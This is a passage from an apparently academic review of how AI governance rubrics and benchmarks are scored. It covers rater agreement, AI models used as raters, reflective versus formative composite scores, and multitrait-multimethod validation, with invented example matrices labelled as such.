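A yes/no format does not guarantee agreement, however. In the study of child-related incidents, a yes/no item had the lowest coefficient. When reports could not confirm whether harm had fully occurred, Jiao and colleagues asked raters to flag incidents with a plausible worst case. Kappa for the flags was 0.58, while alpha was 0.73 for sorting incidents into a long list of harm categories. Lopsided answers, which lower kappa, may explain part of the gap. But the flag also requires raters to predict how badly an incident could have ended, rather than check a matter of record such as whether a company has published the size of its model.

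The benchmark audit used three scoring levels, yet its raters agreed on 81 of 88 scores. They read published papers and had to record a supporting quotation and its page number for every score above 0. Many of the decisions were also easy, since 58 of the 88 final scores were 0.

Raters can agree on easy cases even when a rubric's anchor is unclear. In the audit, this happened with verification support, which scores whether a benchmark tests how well a model helps users check its answers. Both raters gave all 11 benchmarks a 0, and kappa was undefined because the scores did not vary. Vishwarupe and colleagues then added five more benchmarks. The raters agreed on 39 of the 40 new scores, and the one disagreement was about verification support in a borderline case, HELM, a broad set of tests for language models. One rater gave HELM a point because its metrics on explanations reveal something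 about a model's reasoning. The other gave it a 0 because those metrics serve researchers, not users.

In the main audit, agreement was lowest on specification handling, or whether a benchmark tests how a model deals with unclear requests. The raters agreed on eight of 11 benchmarks, for a kappa of 0.58. They had trouble separating level 1, where clarification happens incidentally, from level 2, where the benchmark explicitly measures it. Kappa is fragile with so few benchmarks. One rater gave τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents, a 1 and the other gave it a 2. If both had given it a 1, kappa would have been 0.70.

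One rater also appears to have been more lenient, giving the higher score in six of the seven disagreements, including all three on specification handling. Seven cases are too few to be sure, but a difference like this would bias a comparison between domains if each rater scored only one domain.

### Written intentions and working controls

Huang and colleagues found that their assessors disagreed most where a project's documentation described a practice but no separate file showed it was in force. For example, developers may state on a security page that they scan their code for vulnerabilities. A configuration file for an automatic check that stops unsafe code from entering the program would be stronger evidence.

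The two assessors disagreed about which program was better on vulnerability scanning, even though they had consulted the same permitted files from the same frozen versions. The first gave KServe a 0 and vLLM a 2, while the second gave KServe a 2 and vLLM a 1. But both ranked KServe higher overall. The first gave KServe 16 points in total and vLLM 12, and the second gave KServe 19 and vLLM 12.

Raters would face the same difficulty with human oversight. An employer's policy may authorize recruiters to overrule a ranking tool even though no record shows that a recruiter has ever done so. One rater could give credit for the authority, while another could require evidence of its use. An anchor such as "a trained person can override outputs" permits both readings. The 2025 transparency index avoids the problem by asking a narrower question. One of its indicators covers whether a developer discloses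 having a body that reviews important issues before it deploys a model. Two raters can usually settle that from a web page, without having to judge whether the body has ever delayed a release.

When the evidence remained unclear, Huang and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. This rule is simple and easy to audit, but it could bias comparisons between deployment domains. Suppose the law requires hospitals to log every override, while recruiters only describe their reviews in a policy. Raters would be unsure about the recruiters more often, so the rule would lower the recruiters' scores more often, even if they overruled their tools just as often as clinicians did.

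The team also argues that differences of one level are unlikely to change the final results much, but its own scoring rules give some reason to doubt this. The framework uses the control scores to rate how feasible various attacks are, and it gives an attack the highest feasibility if any core defence against it has a strength of 0. The difference between a 0 and a 1 can therefore change an attack's rating. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. How many final ratings would change depends on which defences those controls support.

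An automated solver checked 302 conditions on the framework's rules, such as that stronger controls never make an attack more feasible, and found no violations. This is useful assurance about the arithmetic, but it does not cover how assessors read the files, which happens before the rules apply. Huang and colleagues write that, with the files and the rubric fixed, the evidence, not the assessor's discretion, determines the scores. That is hard to reconcile with their own exercise, in which two assessors differed on 40% of the scores under those conditions.

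Raters of the child-related incidents had to judge motives and causes, often from short news reports. They agreed least when distinguishing improper from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules. Krippendorff's alpha for types of failure was 0.67, the lowest value at which Krippendorff allows tentative conclusions. He recommends a value above 0.80 for firm ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

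One of their worked examples shows how much the coding of an incident depends on the rule for choosing a category. At a high school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The scheme allows one primary failure per incident, the one most directly involved in the harm. The team chose the detector's unreliability as the primary failure and recorded the lack of human confirmation before the police response as a contributing factor, which is not counted. Yet the team observes that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the procedure around it. A rater focused on oversight could reasonably have chosen the missing confirmation instead. The rule simplifies the data but lowers the count of oversight failures.

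### Training, pilots and calibration

Vishwarupe and colleagues piloted their rubric on two benchmarks before their raters coded the rest. The pilot revealed two anchors that were unclear at the boundary between 0 and 1, and the team tightened both. One concerned the difference between correcting a model's mistake and merely asking it to elaborate. This kind of revision takes little effort and improves the rubric for later users as well as for the two people in the study.

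In a separate test, the team had the same raters grade 180 transcripts of AI models responding to medical, legal and technical requests. The raters then discussed their disagreements, agreed on stricter anchors and scored all 180 transcripts again. In one transcript, a model said it would work through a legal question in three steps and then immediately carried out all three. One rater treated this as proposing a plan and getting the user's confirmation. The other objected that the model had not waited for an answer, and they decided that confirmation requires the model to pause.

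In the second round, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, except in one case where it was undefined because every score was 0. These are good results for two people who had just discussed examples from the same set, but they are weaker evidence of how a new rater would do with only the written anchors. Giving fresh transcripts to people who had missed the discussion would test the improved rubric more fairly.

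Training may well explain part of the audit's high agreement, but these studies cannot show how much. None of the teams gave the same cases to both trained and untrained raters, and the studies with the most and least agreement also differed in their scales, evidence and subjects.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how people who were not trained assessors classified AI systems under the EU's AI Act, which sets different legal duties for each of four risk levels. The researchers built a web tool that leads users through questions to a classification, and 78 employees of a large international company tried it. Eleven used it while researchers watched, each with an AI application from their own work. The other 67 used it alone and then filled in a questionnaire. The tool recorded how long this group spent on each question and which help they opened. Participants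 had difficulty interpreting the Act's legal definitions and scope. Clear explanations and practical examples improved the process considerably.

The difficulty over definitions would probably lead raters to disagree, and the consequences could be large. One early question is whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which depends partly on whether it infers its responses or only follows fixed rules. A user who answers no places the software outside the Act's scope, while a colleague who answers yes may go on to classify it as high-risk.

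The observed sessions cannot show how often this would happen, because each participant classified a different application. The 11 applications included contract review, battery disassembly and power grid monitoring. This variety was good for finding a wide range of problems, but measuring agreement would have required several people to classify the same application.

The Act's categories also overlap. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a system can be both high-risk and limited-risk, and their tool allows both answers. If a rubric forced raters to choose one, two people who understood the law perfectly could still disagree.

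### Agreement within each deployment domain

None of these studies reports agreement separately by deployment domain in its main results. The transparency index gives one agreement rate for each edition, although its 2025 edition covers companies that sell mainly to businesses and others that sell mainly to consumers. Jiao and colleagues pool incidents involving schools, toys, social media and companion chatbots.

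Vishwarupe and colleagues used 180 transcripts covering medical, legal and technical requests, but their main results break kappa down by AI model rather than by domain. On process steerability, which is whether users can control how a model reaches its answer, the same raters using the same anchors had a kappa of 1.00 for transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.64 for transcripts from GPT-4o. A single pooled coefficient would have hidden this difference, though some of it may come from how the scores were distributed.

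In the security study, the assessors gave identical scores on seven of 15 controls for KServe and 11 of 15 for vLLM. Kappa, calculated separately for each program, is 0.25 for KServe and 0.58 for vLLM. If the two programs were equally hard to score, a gap at least this wide would still appear roughly one time in four, so a study with two systems per domain would be far too small to establish that raters agree less about hiring tools than about hospital tools. Both programs also do similar jobs, so we can't use this comparison to tell whether agreement differs between deployment domains.

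An organization that adopts one of these schemes in hospitals cannot yet assume that the published rate of agreement will hold there. It would have to measure agreement on its own cases.

### AI models as raters

AI models can read far more documents than a human panel, and evaluators already use them as judges in many benchmarks. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent in a more limited role, searching for evidence about six companies that had not submitted transparency reports. The team also searched by hand, and human reviewers then compared the two sets of findings.

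On average, the agent found additional information on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the researchers did so on eight. The agent did better for five of the six companies and tied with the researchers on Alibaba. Its advantage depended on how scattered the evidence was. It found much that people had missed on indicators about how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the evidence was spread across many pages. On indicators about data and computing power, which require close reading of a few long documents, it found almost nothing new and missed up to eight indicators per company.

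The human searchers mostly erred by missing relevant information. The agent also retrieved material that only looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference. The comparison supports using AI to search for evidence more than letting it award the points. It also gives auditors a reason to check the agent's performance in each domain. If hospitals kept their evidence in long technical files and employers spread theirs over many short web pages, an AI search could make employers look better documented than hospitals.

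The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, and Anthropic was one of the six companies. People checked everything the agent found, which limits the risk of favouritism. If a model scored its own developer without such checks, the organizers would need to compare its scores with those from people and from other companies' models.

Agreement between an AI rater and people can also be uninformative when nearly every score is high, as in the evaluation of TERE4AI.

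Organizers also can't assume that one set of scoring instructions will work equally well on every model. In the test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, one instruction told models to state their assumptions and uncertainty and to suggest ways of checking their answers. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 received the top score for verification support on all 12 transcripts with unclear requests. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 out of 2 with that instruction and with each of the other three. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models were answering users' questions rather than grading. But an AI rater also receives its anchors as text in a prompt, so a rewording that fixes an ambiguity for one model may not help another.

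Running the same model repeatedly is a useful test of stability, but it does not produce independent ratings. Consistent answers may reflect the same error repeated, such as mistaking a written oversight policy for working oversight.

A panel of different models has a milder form of this problem. Suppose three raters each answer a yes/no indicator correctly for 90% of systems. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong together on only 0.1% of systems. Now suppose that a shared blind spot makes all three wrong on the same 8% of systems, while their few remaining mistakes are independent. Each rater is still right 90% of the time, but the panel behaves very differently:

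| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 73% | 94% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | About 1 in 730 | About 1 in 12 |
| Majority answer is right | 97% | 92% |

The panel with the blind spot agrees more often, so its kappa would probably be higher, but its unanimous answers are much less trustworthy. A majority vote barely improves on a single rater.

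The way AI models are trained likely leads them to share some mistakes. Wan and colleagues note that developers train almost all models on publicly available data, either from existing datasets or from text they collect from the web. Some developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones. If the web contains many polished governance policies but few accounts of how people follow them, several models could learn to give the policies too much weight.

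Organizers often cannot check how much two models have in common. In the 2025 index, only seven of 13 companies disclosed which other models their flagship model depended on. Eight earned no points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and composition. Choosing models from three different companies is sensible, but it is weak evidence that their mistakes are independent.

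Human raters also share mistakes. Two researchers who wrote an indicator together may overlook the same problem, and a calibration meeting can spread one rater's misunderstanding to the other. Agreement is stronger evidence when raters come from different organizations and professions and have learned the rubric only from its text. An organizer can select such raters by asking about their backgrounds, but it is harder to check whether models are independent because their training histories are mostly secret.

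The most direct way to check whether raters make independent mistakes is to give them cases with known answers, such as invented company files with planted faults. If two raters are each wrong on 10% of these cases and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, the second rater adds very little, however often the two agree.

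## Scores that reflect one quality and scores that add up separate parts

Rubrics often average a company's ratings for audit logs, named owners and appeal routes into one accountability score. That score may estimate a single underlying quality that all three ratings reflect, or it may combine three separate arrangements. Statistical tests designed for the first kind of score can give misleading results for the second.

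Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out the distinction in 1991. A reflective model treats each indicator as an effect of the construct. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write it as

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where yᵢ is the score on indicator i, η is the construct, λᵢ is the loading (how much the indicator rises with the construct) and εᵢ is error. Their example is melancholia, which makes people both tired and low in mood. Because the indicators share a cause, they should correlate. On a standardized scale with independent errors, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so two loadings of 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.64. Removing a question about tiredness makes the score less precise, but it still measures melancholia.

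In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n + \zeta$$

Here the x's are the indicators, the γ's are their weights, and ζ is everything else that contributes to the construct. Avila and colleagues give the example of life stress, with job loss, divorce and a death in the family as indicators. We wouldn't expect divorced people to be bereaved more often, so the indicators need not correlate. But a stress score that leaves out bereavement covers less of life stress than one that includes it.

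If ζ is zero, the construct is just the weighted total of its indicators, which statisticians call a composite. *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models* (Bollen, 2011) distinguishes composites from constructs that are caused by their indicators but are more than their weighted total, and argues that validity matters most for the second kind.

### The Apgar score

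The score that the American doctor Virginia Apgar devised for newborns is a standard example of a formative measure. Staff give a baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin color, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and add them up. Five minutes after birth, a total of 7 to 10 is reassuring and a total of 0 to 3 is low, according to Jackson (2025), in *The Apgar score and race*. Whether the signs correlate has no bearing on the score's usefulness, as Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022) point out in *Should indicators be correlated?*

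Disagreement between the signs in an Apgar score can be informative in a way the total doesn't show. Suppose two newborns both have a fast pulse (2 points), grimace when stimulated (1) and move actively (2). One is breathing strongly but is still blue all over, and the other has a healthy color but isn't breathing. Both total 7. The breathing baby is probably recovering, because color lags behind breathing and pulse, while the other has only just begun to struggle.

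The example is less clear-cut than textbooks suggest, since a lack of oxygen can affect all five signs and make them change together. Jackson argues that the real danger is reading the total as a single measure of both a baby's past lack of oxygen and its future health.

### Accountability as a disposition or a sum

Bollen and Adamantios Diamantopoulos suggest a thought experiment, which *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* quotes: imagine a change in the indicator and ask whether the construct would change too. Van Amelsvoort, Fleuren and Kant (2020), in *Improving measurement models in clinical epidemiology*, apply a longer checklist along the same lines. For accountability, such questions have different answers depending on the model:

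| Question | Accountability as a disposition | Accountability as a sum |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds an appeal route. Does its accountability rise? | No, although its score does | Yes |
| Its managers start taking responsibility more seriously. What follows? | Logs, ownership and appeals all tend to improve | Nothing, until they change one of the three |
| Do companies with good logs also have good appeal routes? | Usually | Not necessarily |
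| What happens if the rubric drops appeals? | The score becomes less precise | The score covers something different |

Reading a score as a measure of a supplier's disposition has some appeal, because a buyer may care less about the supplier's current paperwork than about how it will behave after an accident that no indicator covers. Blotenberg and colleagues argue that inferring unmeasured aspects of quality from measured ones makes sense only if the indicators reflect a common cause. A buyer who treats good logs as a sign of general responsibility is therefore relying on a reflective model.

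But the three practices can easily have separate causes. Engineers may keep logs to find bugs, a regulator may demand a named owner, and consumer law may require an appeal route. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, some models scored high on one kind of disclosure and low on another. Bommasani and colleagues gave BLOOMZ, a model hosted by Hugging Face, 86% of the points for disclosures about data labor and none for disclosures about risks. Meta's Llama 2 received 29% for data labor and 57% for risks. Both models average 43% across the two dimensions.

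A harder case is a lender that keeps complete logs and names an owner for every model but gives rejected applicants no way to have a decision reconsidered. If accountability is a disposition, the lender may be highly accountable and merely lack one of the usual signs, so a rubric could drop the appeals indicator without much harm. If accountability is the sum of separate parts, dropping that indicator would turn a score for answerability to the public into a score for internal record-keeping. Treating it as a sum is better for a rubric meant to protect applicants, because a lender's responsible attitude is little use to someone who can't appeal. A researcher studying corporate culture might reasonably treat it as a disposition. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, likewise argues that one construct label can warrant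 different models for different purposes.

Correlations alone cannot show whether indicators are reflective or formative. Van Amelsvoort and colleagues illustrate this with solvents in the air. If the solvents all evaporate from white spirit, a paint solvent with many ingredients, their concentrations rise and fall together and each reflects the amount of white spirit. The same measurements add up to total exposure if the solvents come from separate sources. Accountability indicators could likewise be reflective in banking, if one law drove all three practices, and formative in hiring, if no such law existed there.

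A partial test is available. If one construct causes four indicators and their errors are independent, their correlations must satisfy

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24}$$

because both sides equal the product of all four loadings. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, build a statistical test on equalities of this kind. A clear failure counts against a single common cause. A pass doesn't identify the cause, which could be a law or the rater's general impression of the company.

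### What a failed factor test can show

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying qualities that explain the correlations among indicators, and common tests of measurement invariance compare the resulting loadings and intercepts across groups. These tests therefore assume a reflective model. So does Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha:

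$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where k is the number of indicators, σᵢ² is the variance of each one and σ_T² is the variance of their total. Alpha rises as the indicators correlate more strongly. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* argues that the usual demand for high consistency does not apply to every questionnaire, because items do not always express one underlying construct. Researchers often overlook this. In a convenience sample of clinical measurement studies, van Amelsvoort and colleagues judged that more than half had treated formative measures as reflective.

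Several AI governance indices are designed as composites. Bommasani and colleagues describe theirs as one, and Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index*, scores AI developers by averaging four equally weighted pillars. The accountability pillar covers practices such as independent audits, the handling of reported security flaws and published reviews of incidents. The averaging doesn't assume that a company with good audits also publishes good incident reviews.

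If an index is a composite, a failed factor test may show that the researcher chose the wrong model, not that the index is bad. Trying to repair the "fault" can do real damage. The transparency index's published scores for ten developers on 13 dimensions give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Suppose a designer tries to raise it by repeatedly deleting the dimension whose removal helps most:

| Dimensions deleted | Cronbach's alpha | Llama 2's average | BLOOMZ's average |
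|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 57% | 52% |
| Usage policy | 0.87 | 58% | 55% |
| Usage policy and mitigations | 0.88 | 58% | 60% |
| Usage policy, mitigations and risks | 0.89 | 58% | 66% |

With only ten developers, the alphas are rough estimates. Still, each deletion makes the index look more consistent while removing information a regulator would want. After the deletions, BLOOMZ, which scored zero on both mitigations and risks, ranks above Llama 2.

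The original alpha of 0.86 also shows that a composite can pass a consistency check. Its dimensions may correlate because of how companies release their models. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers who release model weights were more transparent in most areas. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that the companies have a general disposition to be transparent.

Vague anchors and careless raters also weaken correlations, however, and a designer could excuse any disappointing rubric by calling it formative after seeing the results. Kruasom warns against this rationalization. The defense is much more convincing if the designers declared the model in advance and raters agree on the individual indicators. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports often weak correlations among benchmarks for the same safety concept. It treats the failure of individual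 test items to converge as a reason for closer scrutiny that does not by itself prove a benchmark invalid.

According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject formative measurement altogether, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) subtitle their paper *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* "A Minority Report". Truong and Koyejo count a measure as valid only if the construct exists and causes the responses. By that standard, a total of logs, owners and appeals does not measure a construct called accountability, although it can still be a useful summary of three facts. A regulator can use the summary without settling the dispute, as long as nobody treats it as evidence of a deeper trait.

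### What comparability means for a composite

Two composite scores are comparable only if they add up the same parts. For years the US agency that runs Medicare rated hospitals from one to five stars using numbers and types of indicators that varied widely between hospitals. Blotenberg and colleagues report that hospitals reporting more measures were less likely to get five stars. In Germany, changing the set of indicators could move a hospital from the top half of a ranking to the bottom.

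Missing evidence can change what goes into a score even if the rubric stays the same. Mushkani's index therefore includes several scores, among them an "evidence" score that counts unknown indicators as zero and a "known-only" score that leaves them out. Suppose a hospital supplier earns full marks on two of four accountability practices, with no evidence on the others, while a hiring supplier earns full marks on three and a zero on the fourth. The hospital supplier ranks higher on the known-only score (1.00 to 0.75), but the hiring supplier ranks higher on the evidence score (0.75 to 0.50). Mushkani recommends the evidence score for procurement, with minimum levels for each pillar so that a strength in one area can't hide a serious weakness in another. However, counting unknowns as zero penalizes suppliers whose good practices are undocumented.

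The weights must also match across domains. Researchers cannot estimate them from the formative equation alone, because the construct, η, is unobserved. One solution is to add at least two indicators that the construct is supposed to affect, such as experts' overall ratings, and choose the weights that best predict them. But Avila and colleagues explain that the choice of added indicators can change the construct's empirical meaning. If hospital data produced weights of 0.7 for logs and 0.3 for appeals, and hiring data produced 0.2 and 0.8, a supplier with a 3 for logs and a 1 for appeals would score 2.4 in hospitals and 1.4 in hiring. Bainter and Bollen (2014), in *Interpretational Confounding or Confounded Interpretations of Causal Indicators?*, question the evidence that such shifts in meaning are an inherent problem of formative models.

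Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the contents and weights in advance. Equal weights are a reasonable default when no theory favors some indicators, and an earlier version of the UN's Human Development Index used them for longevity, education and living standards. Apgar also left her five signs unweighted to keep the score easy to determine, although they are not equally important, according to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*. But if a rubric weights its indicators equally and has five on documentation and one on appeals, documentation gets five times the weight. Fixed weights also don't suit every purpose. Van Amelsvoort and colleagues note that the same solvents may need different weights for toxicity and for explosiveness.

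Even when composite scores have the same indicators and weights, an indicator may mean different things in different domains. One example is the anchor "an affected person can ask a human to reconsider the decision". A borrower usually knows about a refusal, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software ranked them too low for a recruiter to see. A lending system and a hiring system could both earn full marks, but few job applicants would appeal. Researchers can test this indicator separately by submitting trial appeals in each domain and counting how many receive a proper review, and by asking rejected people whether they knew they could appeal. Many tests of differential item functioning match cases by total score, which works poorly for composites because two systems with the same total may have entirely different strengths.

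If people use the composite to predict harm, researchers should also check whether a given score predicts the same outcomes in each domain. Jackson cites a study in which the five-minute Apgar score predicted mortality better for white non-Hispanic infants than for some other groups, including Black infants. Such a difference is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the problem lies because, as Jackson points out, it is hard to tell whether the score adds to a disparity or reflects an existing one.

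For accountability, even counting the outcomes is difficult. A lender with an accessible appeal route may record more wrongful refusals than one that hears no appeals, because the appeals reveal them. Researchers would get a better count by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions in each domain and count the errors that the company failed to correct.

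## Multitrait-multimethod designs and the test of 56 AI benchmarks

A rater's overall impression of a company can raise or lower all its scores together, which psychologists call a halo effect. Adding raters will not expose this if the same polished policy file impresses them all. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the resulting correlations.

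They start from the premise that every score depends on both the quality being measured and the procedure for measuring it. A document review, for example, picks up how well a company writes as well as its oversight. A method effect is anything a procedure systematically adds to the scores it produces, such as halo.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo effects in 1920, after finding a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. His argument relied on a common-sense guess that the true correlation was lower. Measuring the same traits with a second method provides evidence in place of the guess. In a 1956 study of 166 people that Campbell and Fiske discuss, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. The peers' ratings of intelligence also correlated equally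 with measured effort and measured intelligence (0.46 for both).

### A small matrix for transparency and oversight

In a hypothetical study, researchers score 60 AI systems on transparency and oversight, using three methods for each. Reviewers read each company's documents, interviewers question its staff, and testers run the system. The testers score transparency by checking whether the system's explanations match its behavior, and oversight by counting how many planted errors the people overseeing it catch. Each system gets six scores, so there are 15 correlations between pairs of scores across the 60 systems. Researchers also calculate the reliability of each score, for example by having a second reviewer read the same documents.

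| What the two scores share | Example | Campbell and Fiske's term | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension only | Oversight from documents and oversight from interviews | Monotrait-heteromethod | 6 |
| Method only | Oversight from documents and transparency from documents | Heterotrait-monomethod | 3 |
| Neither | Oversight from documents and transparency from interviews | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 6 |
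| Both | Oversight from documents, scored twice | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | 6 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the pattern:

1. Scores for the same dimension from different methods correlate well above zero. This is the evidence of convergent validity.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between scores that share neither dimension nor method.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by the same method.
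4. The dimensions relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

The last three requirements concern discriminant validity. Checking for a consistent pattern takes at least three dimensions, because two dimensions have only one relationship between them.

The following invented matrix meets the other requirements. T stands for transparency and O for oversight. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and scores for the same dimension from different methods are in bold.

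| | T, documents | O, documents | T, interviews | O, interviews | T, tests | O, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, documents | (0.80) | | | | | |
| O, documents | 0.33 | (0.65) | | | | |
| T, interviews | **0.56** | 0.15 | (0.65) | | | |
| O, interviews | 0.19 | **0.56** | 0.33 | (0.80) | | |
| T, tests | **0.72** | 0.19 | **0.63** | 0.22 | (0.85) | |
| O, tests | 0.19 | **0.56** | 0.17 | **0.64** | 0.26 | (0.68) |

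The lowest correlation in bold is 0.56, and the highest of the others is 0.33. A system's oversight score from documents gives a buyer a fair prediction of its result in a test of oversight, but a much poorer prediction of its result in a test of transparency.

In this second matrix, method dominates:

| | T, documents | O, documents | T, interviews | O, interviews | T, tests | O, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
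| T, documents | (0.80) | | | | | |
| O, documents | 0.68 | (0.73) | | | | |
| T, interviews | **0.16** | 0.04 | (0.80) | | | |
| O, interviews | 0.05 | **0.12** | 0.69 | (0.80) | | |
| T, tests | **0.20** | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.06 | (0.74) | |
| O, tests | 0.06 | **0.15** | 0.06 | **0.20** | 0.57 | (0.74) |

These scores are slightly more reliable on average than those in the first matrix, so anyone choosing by rater agreement alone would pick the worse rubric. The correlations in bold are still higher than those between scores that share neither a dimension nor a method, which suggests some validity. But with 60 systems, a correlation below about 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations between different dimensions scored by the same method are also three to five times as high as those in bold. Someone who had only the document scores would see good reliability and a correlation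 of 0.68 between the dimensions, and might conclude that transparent companies also tend to oversee their systems well.

Real matrices can be this bad. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, peers' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait, and these were the four best of eight traits. When military officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, only one of 11 qualities met even the requirement that the two groups' ratings of the same quality correlate more highly than their ratings of different qualities.

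When two methods disagree about oversight, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: both methods may be poor, one may measure something else, or oversight may not be a single quality. The third is a real possibility for a formative score, whose parts need not correlate. If documents measure a reviewer's written authority and tests measure the reviewer's vigilance, a weak correlation between them is no reason to discard either. Discriminant validity is also never complete, because showing that oversight differs from transparency does not show that it differs from, say, a company's overall spending on compliance.

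### Why the methods must be independent

Both invented matrices come from the same simple model:

$$y_{dm} = \lambda_{dm} D_d + \mu_{dm} M_m + \varepsilon_{dm}$$

Here y is a system's score on dimension d by method m, D is its true standing on the dimension, M is whatever the method adds, and ε is random error. The true correlation between transparency and oversight is 0.30 in both matrices. In the second one, the documents' influence (μ) is 0.8 for both dimensions, while the dimensions' own influence (λ) is 0.4 for transparency and 0.3 for oversight. The correlation between the two document scores is therefore

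$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.68$$

and nearly all of it comes from the method.

So far we have assumed that the three methods have nothing in common. Suppose that interviewed staff mostly repeat the policy manual that the document reviewers have read, so that M for documents and M for interviews correlate at 0.5. This adds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 to every correlation between a document score and an interview score. The two transparency scores now correlate at 0.48 instead of 0.16, which looks like respectable convergent validity, although neither method measures transparency any better.

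Elsewhere in the matrix, the correlation between transparency measured from documents and oversight measured from interviews rises by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.37, so the advantage of the matching dimension is still only 0.11. Campbell and Fiske accept that complete independence is rare and recommend judging validity by this difference. They also place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods possible and validity is agreement between the most different ones. Agreement between two auditors reading the same file is therefore at the reliability end.

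Independent methods can be hard to arrange when the subjects are AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix that compares a new questionnaire with an established personality questionnaire. Because both are questionnaires, agreement between them is a fairly weak test. The study also had people rate a sample of 300 of the models' responses, which gave a more independent check on whether the new questionnaire predicted behavior. The researchers gave these ratings priority over those of AI judges because the judges might share biases with the models.

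### Factor models and a second use of the design

Statisticians later turned the comparison of correlations into formal models. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the main versions in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. The fullest version estimates a factor for every dimension and every method, and allows correlations among the dimensions and among the methods. It is closest to the original idea but often fails to produce a usable solution, even on data simulated to fit it.

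The example above is too small for this model. It would have to estimate 12 loadings, one correlation between the dimensions and three between the methods, or 16 unknowns from 15 correlations. A third dimension would provide enough correlations, though the estimates might still be unstable.

Simpler versions are more stable because they restrict the method effects. One treats the methods as uncorrelated, which would be a mistake if staff were repeating the manual. Another drops the factor for one of the methods. A third has no method factors and lets the unexplained parts of scores from the same method correlate. Experts disagree about which is best.

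Marsh and colleagues prefer to keep the original comparisons but apply them to correlations corrected for measurement error. The correction can be considerable. In the first matrix, the oversight scores from documents and interviews correlate at 0.56 and have reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.80. Without random error they would correlate at

$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.78$$

This prevents a noisy method from looking invalid merely because it is noisy. It does not remove a method effect, which is systematic.

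The second factor in the design can be something other than a method. Marsh and colleagues used school subjects, measuring five constructs, including self-concept and achievement, in five subjects for 18,047 students in four countries. The average correlation between the same construct in two subjects was 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than for different constructs in different subjects but only 0.04 higher than for different constructs in the same subject. So a student's self-concept in mathematics was only slightly more closely related to self-concept in physics than to other attitudes and results in mathematics.

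Deployment domains could take the place of school subjects. Researchers could ask whether a company's oversight in hospitals resembles its oversight in hiring more than it resembles its transparency in hospitals. Every student had a score in every subject, but a hiring tool has no hospital score, so the study would have to compare companies that sell in both markets.

### 53 models and 56 benchmarks

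The largest application of this reasoning to AI concerns benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's responses. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues reported on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

Developers often described what their benchmarks measured in vague or inconsistent terms, so the team grouped the benchmarks under shared labels. For example, it put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under safety detection. A weak correlation within a group could therefore mean that a benchmark is poor, or that two good benchmarks measure different versions of the concept.

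The team dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model barely outscored the median one. On the other four, models' rankings depended on whether they answered in the expected format. One of these, bAbI, had instructions to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-word route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52. A badly worded rubric anchor can likewise penalize companies that follow the instructions.

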